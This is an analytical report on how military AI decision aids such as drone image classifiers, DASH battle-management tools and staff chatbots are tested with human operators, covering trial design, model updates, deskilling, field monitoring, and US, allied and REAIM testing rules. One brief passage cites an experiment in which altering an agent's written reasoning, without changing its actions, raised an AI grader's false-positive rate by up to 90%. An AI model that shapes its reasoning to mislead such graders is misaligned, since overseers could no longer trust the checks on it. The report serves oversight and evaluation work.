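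The shortage of operators also makes it hard to validate a simulation of them. The best check would be to have the simulation predict the result of a new trial, then run that trial with real analysts. But if 16 of 20 analysts catch the error, predictions of 65% and 90% would both fall within the confidence interval. Simulated operators are still useful for screening designs, but a programme shouldn't combine their results with those of real people.

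### The DASH experiments of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasted about two weeks in Las Vegas, where software teams built AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The results became widely known because in the third experiment the best tool's plans were twice as likely to be judged workable as human planners' plans.

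*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first sprint, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) of the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) of the third. The table also includes the human and AI times for DASH 2 that a general gave reporters.

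| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Match weapons to targets | Draw up whole plans |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Operators | US, Canadian | US | US, Canadian, British |
| People alone | No time given | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| AI or team | Team decided seven times faster | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |
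| AI errors | On par with people | On par with people | No hallucinations seen |

None of the official accounts gives the number of operators, and the DASH 3 account also omits the number of plans behind its percentages. The gap between 48% for human plans and 97% for AI plans is probably too large to be luck. With only 25 human plans and 33 AI plans, all independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 30–67% and 85–99%. The other details matter more for interpreting the gap.

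Secondary reports have made errors in the figures and dates. The Lithuanian news site Diena.lt swapped two percentages, reporting that the AI was 97% faster and that 90% of its plans were acceptable. The Bulgarian newspaper Trud matched the percentages correctly but dropped "up to" from "up to 90% faster". SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* dates DASH 2 to September and DASH 3 to December, although official photographs date them to July and September.

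The official speeds aren't quite consistent either. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, not under one. For DASH 2, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from the general's figures that the AI was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said it was 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The first figure measures how fast the software lists plans. Ohlund's may measure something else, such as the time until the first useful recommendation, but the published accounts don't define it.

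### How the comparisons were set up

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a scenario with only their usual tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. This is group 1 of the crossover without group 2, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from easier scenarios. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a seven-fold drop in decision time, but smaller differences in quality would be hard to interpret.

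The software also changed while people were using it. DefenseScoop's reporter, who watched part of DASH 2, saw developers sitting beside battle managers during 45-minute runs and using their comments to improve the tools. This is an excellent way to do developmental testing, but it tends to overstate how well other crews would do, because the tools had been adjusted to these operators and this kind of scenario. The Air Force also said that a single fix would have raised one DASH 2 tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but the developers would need to test that prediction on problems they hadn't seen.

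The DASH 3 headline compares the best tool with the average human crew. The highest of several scores usually overstates how reliable that tool is. If seven tools were each 80% reliable and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91% by luck alone. The tool that scored 97% is very likely good, but it would be fairer to retest it on new problems, or to compare it with the best human crew as well as the average one.

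The human planners and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the company behind the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts for its software. Nobody reported doing the same for the human planners, who had to remember the material under pressure. They might have done better than 48% with a good reference sheet.

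### Who planned and who judged

The human planners were junior and senior military personnel who rotated through the experiment. But Ohlund said he had deliberately taken them outside their normal training, giving them one hour to solve problems that involved space, cyber and naval forces. Most had experience of air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Operators in DASH 2 had already told DefenseScoop that other services' weapons were a challenge, and one said he lacked the training to make full use of them.

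This is the opposite of testing with a golden crew. It makes the 48% a poor estimate of what skilled joint planners can do, or of what these planners do in their ordinary jobs. It may still be a fair baseline if the Air Force intends to give such problems to air battle managers. In that case, a training course is an obvious alternative to the software, and the experiment should have included an arm with trained planners.

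The Air Force evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense. Henley doesn't name the judges or explain what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", and the published accounts don't mention whether the judges knew which plans came from software. These omissions matter because the Air Force was also running the programme, and because the mistakes can be hard to see. Major General Robert Claude said errors in DASH 2 were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. If 80% of a tool's plans are sound and judges miss half the flawed ones, the tool will score 90%.

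The 97% is also harder to interpret because DASH 3's simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves, so the trial may have been unlikely to catch a tool that ignored how cloud affects a sensor. Ohlund's team also saw no hallucinations. By the 3/*n* rule, the true hallucination rate could still be as high as about 10% if the team checked 30 plans, or 1% if it checked 300.

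A better procedure, which takes fairly little effort, is to rewrite every plan in the same format and remove anything that reveals its source. At least two outside experts then score each plan against criteria fixed beforehand, and the evaluators report how often the experts disagreed. If two experts disagree on a quarter of the plans, a difference of a few points between tools is very weak evidence that one tool is better.

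### What the comparison says about teams

DASH 3 was a human-machine teaming experiment, but its published percentages describe only people alone and the best AI alone. They don't show how many of the final plans were viable after people had worked with the AI. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her comment suggests that operators improved some plans, but it doesn't show how often they did, or how often they made a good plan worse.

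The earlier experiments came closer. DASH 1 reported the human-machine team's decision time, but its count of valid solutions came from the software. DASH 2's final demonstrations compared people working alone with human-machine teams on speed, quantity and quality, but most of the published results describe the machine's recommendations. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operator performance, workload and teamwork, which would help fill the gap.

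AI tools can produce more options than a team can review. Two DASH 2 tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid. An operator would have only 0.6 seconds to look at each of the 6,000 solutions, so operators depend on the software's ranking. Testers should therefore score the options that operators actually choose. They could also place a flawed plan at the top of the list and see whether anyone rejects it.

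Ohlund, more cautious than some of the headlines, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace planners, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The experiments show that software can quickly produce options in a task where people are slow, and that two weeks of development can be enough to test this, but they don't yet show how much using it improves a crew's performance.

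The Air Force continued the series in May 2026, when it combined three kinds of tool into one workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). In July it ran another DASH, which Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes as a two-week experiment with Air Force and Space Force operators. After the May event, Captain Adam Sochia said that with the tool his team could finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. But the team had also had a week of practice. If half the crews had started with the tool and half without it, the Air Force could have measured how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from practice.

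## Testing again when the model, the users or the mission change

Developers improved the DASH 2 tools while battle managers were using them, so a score from the first day would not have applied to the tools as they were on the last day. Fielded systems also change, though usually more slowly. The drone unit's trial result applies only to one version of the classifier, one group of analysts and one set of conditions, and is no longer valid when any of these changes enough. Updates may come every month, and trials with people are too expensive to repeat that often.

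### How a better model can make the team worse

Analysts learn where a classifier tends to fail and look harder there. Suppose version 1 often fails on vehicles under camouflage netting, and the analysts know it. Version 2 handles netting well but fails on vehicles with trailers, which version 1 labelled correctly. Nobody tells the analysts. For 10,000 objects, the results might be:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
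|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Wrong labels of the familiar kind | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong labels of the new kind | 0 | 600 |
| Wrong labels the analysts correct | 700 | 250 |
| Correction rate (c) | 70% | 36% |
| Right labels the analysts spoil | 90 | 186 |
| Wrongful override rate (o) | 1% | 2% |
| Team accuracy | 96.1% | 93.6% |

The analysts still catch 70% of the familiar errors but only 30% of the new ones. They also keep overturning labels near netting, most of which are now right. The team's performance has fallen by two and a half points even though the model's has improved by three.

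Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) produced this effect in an online game, described in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label boxes as defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with nothing for that box. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so players who always accepted would also earn nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

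Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced errors on kinds of box Marvin had previously got right, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. Players saw the result after every box, so they could learn the new errors. Drone analysts, who seldom get such feedback, may take much longer to adjust.

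Developers can look for this problem before any analyst sees the update. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Version 2 scores 8,400 / 9,000, or 93%. A version with the same 93% accuracy but no new errors would score 100%. If c and o stayed at 70% and 1%, the team's accuracy with that version would be 97.0%.

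The researchers also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Most updates to a mature system add proportionally less data, so they may be more compatible. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, and the initial gains came with little loss of performance.

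Even users who know about an update may not know what it changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this "update opacity". He adds that copies of a system can start to behave differently if each site retrains its own. An analyst who moves between two drone units could then encounter different errors in systems with the same product name.

People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 online participants corrected a software agent as it crossed a grid of rewards and hazards, then compared its old and new versions. One group saw both versions on the grid where they had just corrected the agent. When the update had made the agent worse overall, this group chose the better version only 42.0% of the time. Another group, which saw the versions on a grid where their scores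 differed most, chose it 72.7% of the time. The study used a simple game with a known scoring rule, but the drone unit could easily copy the method by showing analysts verified clips on which the two versions disagree.

### Users who change while the software stays the same

Analysts may get better at spotting the classifier's errors with experience, or they may stop looking for them. They may also lose the skill of reading video without labels.

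Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this kind of loss with fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. For a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, they first screened participants with a test taken without AI. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, which is probably the fairer estimate.

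Participants who mostly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, and those who asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap. The same objection applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who requested help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. People who find puzzles hard are likely to ask for more help.

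Both studies lasted minutes and used novices. Colonoscopy is closer to the drone analyst's job, because trained people search live video for small objects while software marks candidates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures without AI. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods and other measures of detection did not significantly decline.

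A Norwegian trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it, but the last figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

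It is unclear whether AI erodes expert skill, but a unit can check its own analysts by having them label some verified clips without the classifier every few months. If their scores fall, the unit can schedule regular practice without it.

### New conditions, same software

A test result can also become outdated when the enemy adapts, even if the software and the analysts stay the same. In the earlier invented results for hard and misleading clips, analysts averaged 90% with the classifier and 79% alone, and the classifier made convincing errors on 2% of clips. Suppose the enemy learns to cause such errors on 20% of clips, and the additional misleading clips replace easy ones. If analysts do as well as before on each kind of clip, they would average 79% with the classifier and 77% alone, so its benefit would fall from about 11 percentage points to about 2.

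Snow, a new camera or a move from farmland to towns can have similar effects. Developers call this dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use. They usually retrain the model on new footage, but this brings back the problem of unfamiliar errors.

### Which changes need people

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, call periodic or event-driven revalidation essential. They leave the choice of events to each programme. The drone unit might divide them like this:

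| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Software fix that alters no labels on verified footage and no timings | Model tests only |
| Retrained classifier, or a new threshold for the label "vehicle" | Model tests, then a short check with analysts |
| New screen layout or explanation | Short check |
| Analysts with different training, or six months since the last check | Short check, including clips without labels |
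| New terrain, season, camera or enemy decoys | Model tests and a short check on new footage; full trial if either result drops |
| Analyst vetoes reports instead of approving them, or must work faster than in the trial | Full trial |
| Labels used for a new purpose, such as choosing targets instead of giving warnings | Full trial |

For the short check, six analysts might each work through 60 clips in half a day. Forty of the clips stay the same between updates so that testers can compare scores. Testers choose the other 20 from footage on which the old and new versions disagree, picking them so that about 20 of the 60 labels are wrong. Developers shouldn't see any of the clips, since they might tune the classifier to them. Testers also need to replace some of the 40 occasionally, because analysts will start to remember them.

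Six analysts given 20 errors each provide 120 observations for estimating c. If results from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to about 41 independent observations, and the margin of error on a c of 70% is ±14 points. The check would very likely reveal version 2's fall to 36%, but could easily miss a fall to 60%. If c drops below a limit set beforehand, the unit runs a full trial or goes back to the earlier version.

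A two-day full trial with 20 operators after each of 12 updates a year would take 480 operator-days, or 24 working days per operator. Twelve short checks and two full trials would take 116 operator-days, 36 for the checks and 80 for the trials. The unit could also combine the monthly updates into four releases, which would reduce full trials to 160 operator-days a year, but a known fault might then stay in the field for three months.

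A unit can go back to the earlier version only if it has kept that version in working order. Going back is also another update for the analysts, who may have stopped checking under netting after a month with version 2. The best time to go back is within days, before they have adapted to version 2.

### What field logs can and cannot show

Between trials, the software can log every override and response time at almost no cost. The difficulty is that the unit usually doesn't know which labels were right. The log shows only the share of all labels that analysts overturn:

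override share = (1 − a)c + a·o

With accuracy (a) at 90%, c at 70% and o at 1%, this is 7.9%. Suppose it falls to 4% over the summer. The log is consistent with two very different explanations:

| | The classifier improved | The analysts stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 95.7% | 90% |
| Correction rate (c) | 70% | 31% |
| Override share | 4% | 4% |
| Team accuracy | 97.7% | 92.2% |
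| Wrong labels in 200 accepted ones | About 3 | About 14 |

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. Response times have the same weakness. The paper recommends that forces record when operators reject recommendations and why.

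The last row of the table suggests a better check, in which an expert with plenty of time re-examines 200 randomly chosen labels that analysts accepted. The number of errors will usually show which explanation is right. If the video itself is ambiguous, this check fails, and only a patrol or another sensor can settle what the object was.

Incident reports supply cases that nobody thought to test, such as a patrol that finds a tractor where the unit had reported a launcher. They can't give an error rate, because some errors never get reported. Somebody who goes to look can discover a false report, but a vehicle that the team missed may drive away without anyone knowing. Analysts will also report fewer of their own mistakes if they expect punishment. A month with few incidents is therefore weak evidence that the system is working well, though a sudden cluster is a good reason to retest.

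### General-purpose language models

Unlike a classifier that only gives one of two labels, a general-purpose language model may do several tasks, such as summarising reports and drafting orders. Each task needs its own evidence, because an officer who catches invented facts in a summary may miss an impossible timing in an order. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that someone who sees an AI do well on one task may have high expectations of it on the next, even when the tasks are very different.

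Testers also have to define what counts as an error. One way is to treat each factual statement in a summary as a label. Testers can then plant some false statements and count how many of them the officer removes (c) and how many true statements the officer removes (o). Language models often state false things as fluently as true ones, so testers could present the same error in confident and in doubtful wording to see how much tone affects whether the officer removes it.

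A model can also give different answers to the same question. One that answers a question badly one time in five will still pass three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³). Setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero makes its answers more consistent, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that the answers can still vary substantially. Testers therefore need to run each question many times, then show operators a sample that includes the bad answers. Using another AI to grade the answers saves labour, but the grader needs testing too. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

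Richard and colleagues focus mainly on agents, which are AI systems that choose their own steps and tools. Some agents keep a memory, so their behaviour can change without an update. In one scenario, an officer starting a shift inherits a picture of the area in which the system has mixed real observations with its own inferences. The software version has not changed, so nothing triggers a retest. Richard and colleagues propose an expiry date and a named person responsible for acting on it, both of which help here.

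Official guidance has been slow to cover generative AI. The Department of Defense left generative AI testing out of its February 2025 guidebook, deferring it to later editions. According to Helmer and colleagues, Conroy had already called in Seoul for new standards for general-purpose AI that cover qualities such as truthfulness, usability and productivity gains.

### Language models with military staff

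Most of the public evidence from military staffs comes from exercises without a control group. A brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division gave each staff section its own chatbot and took the chatbots to a large exercise in April 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said it could send out a warning order in under half an hour and that battalions had their orders ready 72 hours ahead of time. The staff didn't use AI to develop courses of action, because Bell thinks language models don't understand three-dimensional space.

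The brigade also used AI to process more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. Bell said this helped the brigade respond faster than the opposing force. If the software had misread 1% of the reports, it would have made 250 errors, and the staff would have had little time to find them at that pace. Testers could plant 50 known reports in the stream and track what the staff did with each one.

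Military colleges have also run experiments. One at the US Army's Command and General Staff College asked whether AI could produce mission analysis as good as a human staff's, and whether AI personas could stand in for missing specialists, according to Small Wars Journal. Small Wars Journal (2026) also says that AI increased the amount of work participants got through in a wargame there in November 2025. The college's faculty have led the Army's adoption of AI in education, so such findings would be more persuasive with independent judges. War on the Rocks, discussing planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, says that enthusiasm has outpaced results and that success depends on whether institutions adapt their procedures. If so, a trial that adds a chatbot without changing staff procedures may understate what the chatbot could do.

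A pilot study by the Brazilian Air Force, *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), is smaller but has a clearer design. Four image analysts used their usual tools to answer questions on doctrine and write a reconnaissance report from an image. The researchers compared their results with those of language models running on a single workstation without a network. This phase scored the analysts and the models separately, but did not score analysts working with the models. It is a sensible first step, provided the researchers repeat the same tasks with analysts using the AI.

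### Telling commanders where the evidence stops

Boardman wanted test results to reach the people who decide on a system's use, but a commander who hears only "93% accurate" can't tell whether the figure applies to tonight's mission. Kapusta and colleagues limit their definition of assurance to a system "operating within its defined scope", so a report has to make that scope plain. For the drone unit, it could fit on a card:

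> We tested classifier version 2 in March with 20 analysts chosen at random. They caught about 7 in 10 wrong labels over farmland, 6 in 10 over desert and 2 in 10 over towns. Every report over towns needs confirmation from a second source. We have not tested the classifier at night, against decoys or at more than 15 objects a minute. This result expires on 1 September, or earlier if the classifier, the analysts' role or the enemy's methods change. The unit's operations officer decides whether to extend it.

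The card separates towns, where the team did badly, from night, where its performance is unknown. If the report left night out, a busy reader might assume that the team does fine at night. Each figure also needs its margin of error on the back of the card, because scores of 7 and 6 out of 10 may not reflect a real difference.

A commander under attack may still reasonably decide to use the classifier at night, but the card makes clear that this use is untested and risky. Testers can test the card by describing five planned missions to commanders, including one at night, and asking which ones the evidence covers. If commanders often get the night mission wrong, the card needs rewriting.

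## What official rules require and who can carry out the tests

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires test strategies to include a "model card" that sets out an AI model's abilities, limits and scores. This card is somewhat like the one the drone unit might give its commander, but it describes only the software. The manual also requires testers to evaluate the human-AI team, so it is the most direct official US requirement for human-centred testing. However, it does not cover generative AI, and the office that oversees it lost about half its staff in 2025.

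### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers AI-enabled systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, and concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The drone classifier is a typical case. Testers must collect the data needed to judge effectiveness and suitability, and the manual lists eight human-machine items that have to inform their judgement. The drone unit might measure them like this:

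| Item in the manual | Possible measurement in the drone unit |
|---|---|
| The tasks of the system, including the human, and what might prevent it from achieving its goals | A written function allocation, checked in free play |
| Usability | Reversed decisions, time per label, a survey |
| Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload | Team accuracy, and time from first appearance to report |
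| How well users can predict and interpret the system, including outside its expected performance | Predicting the classifier's labels on unseen clips, some of them in snow |
| "Confidence between the user and the DoD system" | Correction and wrongful override rates in each type of terrain |
| Users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Seeded errors, followed through to the cancel button |
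| Instructions and resources for users | The prediction exercise before and after the course |
| Effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming | Analyst alone, classifier alone and both together |

A programme that measured all eight items well would learn a great deal about its team, but the manual leaves most of the methods open, so the measurements in the right-hand column are only suggestions. The manual has no minimum number of operators, no pass mark and no instruction to compare the team with the human alone and the AI alone. A programme could try to cover "confidence" with a short trust survey, even though Porter and Fealing found no correlation between survey scores and reliance. The manual also describes workload as how much work the system can handle, so a tester could report labels per minute without checking whether the analyst is exhausted. Another paragraph does, however,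 call for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

Each programme must also include a "human-machine teaming evaluation strategy" in its overall test strategy. This could be the most useful requirement, since a programme that plans for analysts early can budget for them. Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data, and withhold it from the developers.

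The duties continue after fielding. The programme needs a monitoring plan that identifies changes in design or environment that may call for more testing, and its manager must set the criteria that trigger a retest. Testers must support ways to alert users, disengage the system or return to an earlier version, and must make it possible to detect dataset shift ("data drift" in the manual). These provisions mostly concern the model and its surroundings. They don't cover analysts who stop checking or lose their skills, so a programme could comply and still miss these problems.

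The manual is binding, but the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for systems on the office's oversight list. Test agencies in the armed services run most trials, while the director's office, known as DOT&E, reviews their plans and writes independent reports on the results.

### The systems it leaves out

The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards by trial and error) and "other advanced types of AI". The department promises to update it when test procedures for these systems mature. The exclusion was defensible in 2024, since a binding rule based on poor methods could have made programmes collect useless data. But it now covers much of what the department most wants to use, including chatbots for staff officers and agents built on language models.

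The manual could also cover only part of a single platform. If Maven's object detector uses supervised learning, the manual covers how analysts respond to its labels, but not how officers respond to a legal justification drafted by a language model. Where the manual does not apply, federal law still requires operational testing of major programmes, and its parent policy, Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, still governs how testers do it. But a chatbot that the department buys as a service may never become a major programme.

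There is no public sign that the department has amended the manual. A June 2026 version of Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no change to the parent instruction since December 2024, but it doesn't list the manual, so it can't show whether the manual has changed. A change is likely, though, because DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

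### Guidebooks and other advice

The Department of Defense's two developmental testing guidebooks are more detailed than the manual, but nobody has to follow them. The February 2025 guidebook calls early testing of human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming critical to avoiding costly rework. The September 2025 guidebook, on autonomous systems, says that it "is not a directive" and that its models and measures of human-autonomy teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

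The manual requires testers to evaluate human-machine teams even though the department's own engineers think the measures are immature. Testers can still count how many wrong labels an analyst overturns, which needs no advanced theory. It is harder to define "confidence" or to score a team in which several people and machines share the work. A programme that picks a poor measure may comply with the manual but learn little about how the team performs.

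The two parts of the department also seem to differ on surveys. The September guidebook warns against relying on questionnaires alone, but DOT&E writes that surveys are "often the only means" of evaluating usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. Logs and secondary tasks can measure some of these, but an office with few staff may still favour surveys.

No replacement for the guidebooks seems to be imminent. In April 2026 the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page still pointed to guidance on AI and autonomy, and announced no updates. (The Department of War is the name that the administration has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025.)

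### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's closest equivalent to the US manual is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published its first part, a directive that the ministry's own teams must follow. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. Under these, the ministry must consider how a system affects people throughout the system's life, make sure the relevant people understand its outputs, and show that it is reliable.

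The principles are broader than the US list because they cover everyone a system affects as well as its operators, but they are less specific about evidence. A trial with typical analysts would be an obvious way to show that people understand the outputs, but the principles don't explicitly require one. A programme might also try to show reliability with model tests alone.

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. One calls for testing and assurance of AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and another for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to switch a system off. Neither specifies a trial with operators. NATO leaves much of the detail to national procedures, understandably, since its members buy most of the equipment. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO aims for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. This could help small countries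 with few analysts to spare, provided they use similar displays and procedures.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 technical report from Australia's defence science organisation, is the country's best-known text. It offers a checklist, a risk matrix and a more detailed assurance plan for larger programmes, all as advice rather than policy. Australia and Britain are, however, bound by Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether using a new weapon would be lawful. The article doesn't prescribe how to test the weapon, and lawyers can disagree about whether it covers a decision aid like the drone classifier.

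Of these texts, the US manual calls most explicitly for evaluating the human and the machine together. This comparison covers only wording, and a country with a vaguer rule may still run better trials if it has better test ranges or more analysts.

### REAIM, China and India

The REAIM process has produced political commitments that no one can enforce. About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

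Countries that sign these texts agree on broad aims such as human responsibility, testing and training. Conroy reasonably reads the Blueprint as a reason to test with operators, but a government could endorse the document without running any such tests. The falling number of signatures makes REAIM less likely to produce a detailed common standard soon.

Much less is public about China's military testing. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government called for weapons to remain under human control and for AI to become safer and more reliable. The People's Liberation Army has not published test procedures nearly as detailed as the US manual, so outsiders can't tell how often it tests AI with ordinary operators. This secrecy is only weak evidence about how thoroughly it tests, since an army can test thoroughly without publishing its rules.

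India published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Testers could examine operators under several of these principles, but human-AI team performance isn't a separate principle.

### The smaller US test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York air defence gun. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025, saying an internal review had found functions that slowed the delivery of good systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

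Published figures for the cut vary with what they count:

| Source and measure | Before | After the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Times: civilian and military staff | 94 | 46 | Not given |
| GAO: authorised civilian posts, by area | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Members of Congress: authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | Not given |

The common statement that the office lost half its staff comes from the first row. The third row comes from an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter attributes the figure of 126 to the same GAO report, but the numbers in that report's table add up to 89, and neither document explains the difference.

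By January 2026 the office had regained 15 authorised posts, which may not all have been filled. Its oversight list had fallen from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because DOT&E merged some entries. That works out at just under four programmes per civilian post in January 2026, up from about three before the cut. This fairly modest increase doesn't reflect lost expertise. Officers told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They said this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls would reach troops.

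These officers know the work best, but they also have a stake in the size of their office. GAO's evidence on practical problems is harder to dispute. The order ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's test data, and officers lost access to those data for about two months. The institute also developed the trust and training surveys described earlier, so the office lost some of its help with the measurements that the manual requires. Congress has since told the department to request enough money for such contracts.

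*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), similarly notes that contractors had traditionally filled gaps in the staff's expertise. The manual adds AI experts to each programme's test group but not human factors specialists. A small office could therefore have people who can examine a classifier but nobody who can tell whether a trial with analysts was well designed.

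Many AI projects may never reach the office. The "middle tier" acquisition route lets programmes build prototypes and field equipment quickly. According to the congressional letter, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. GAO reports that officers worried the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests, but it doesn't establish that any service has done so.

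The public can also see less of the test office's work. Senator Warren's office says all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and the letter's signatories argue that Congress always intended the public to have it too. Without these reports, outside researchers would find it hard to check whether testers are evaluating the manual's eight items.

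### New models within 30 days

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts far more weight on speed. In it, the Department of War (2026) told the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to reach forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". One of the strategy's projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian personnel access to AI models. Another will develop agents for work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out attacks.

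The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive its teaming evaluation for a particular programme, but it could not waive the operational tests that the law requires for major programmes.

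A 30-day limit leaves time for some testing with operators. The drone unit's short check takes three operator-days. If three companies each release a model every two months, there are 18 releases a year, and checking each on one task takes 54 operator-days. If the unit uses the models for ten tasks, the total rises to 540. A full trial takes 40 operator-days, so running one for every release would take 720 operator-days a year for a single task.

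When updates are frequent, units therefore have to choose which tasks get a trial. After a few automated tests, a unit could reasonably let staff use a new model to tidy up meeting notes, but keep the old model for target reports until analysts have tried the new one. Testers would also need to prepare verified clips and questions before the release, since doing so afterwards could easily take most of the 30 days.

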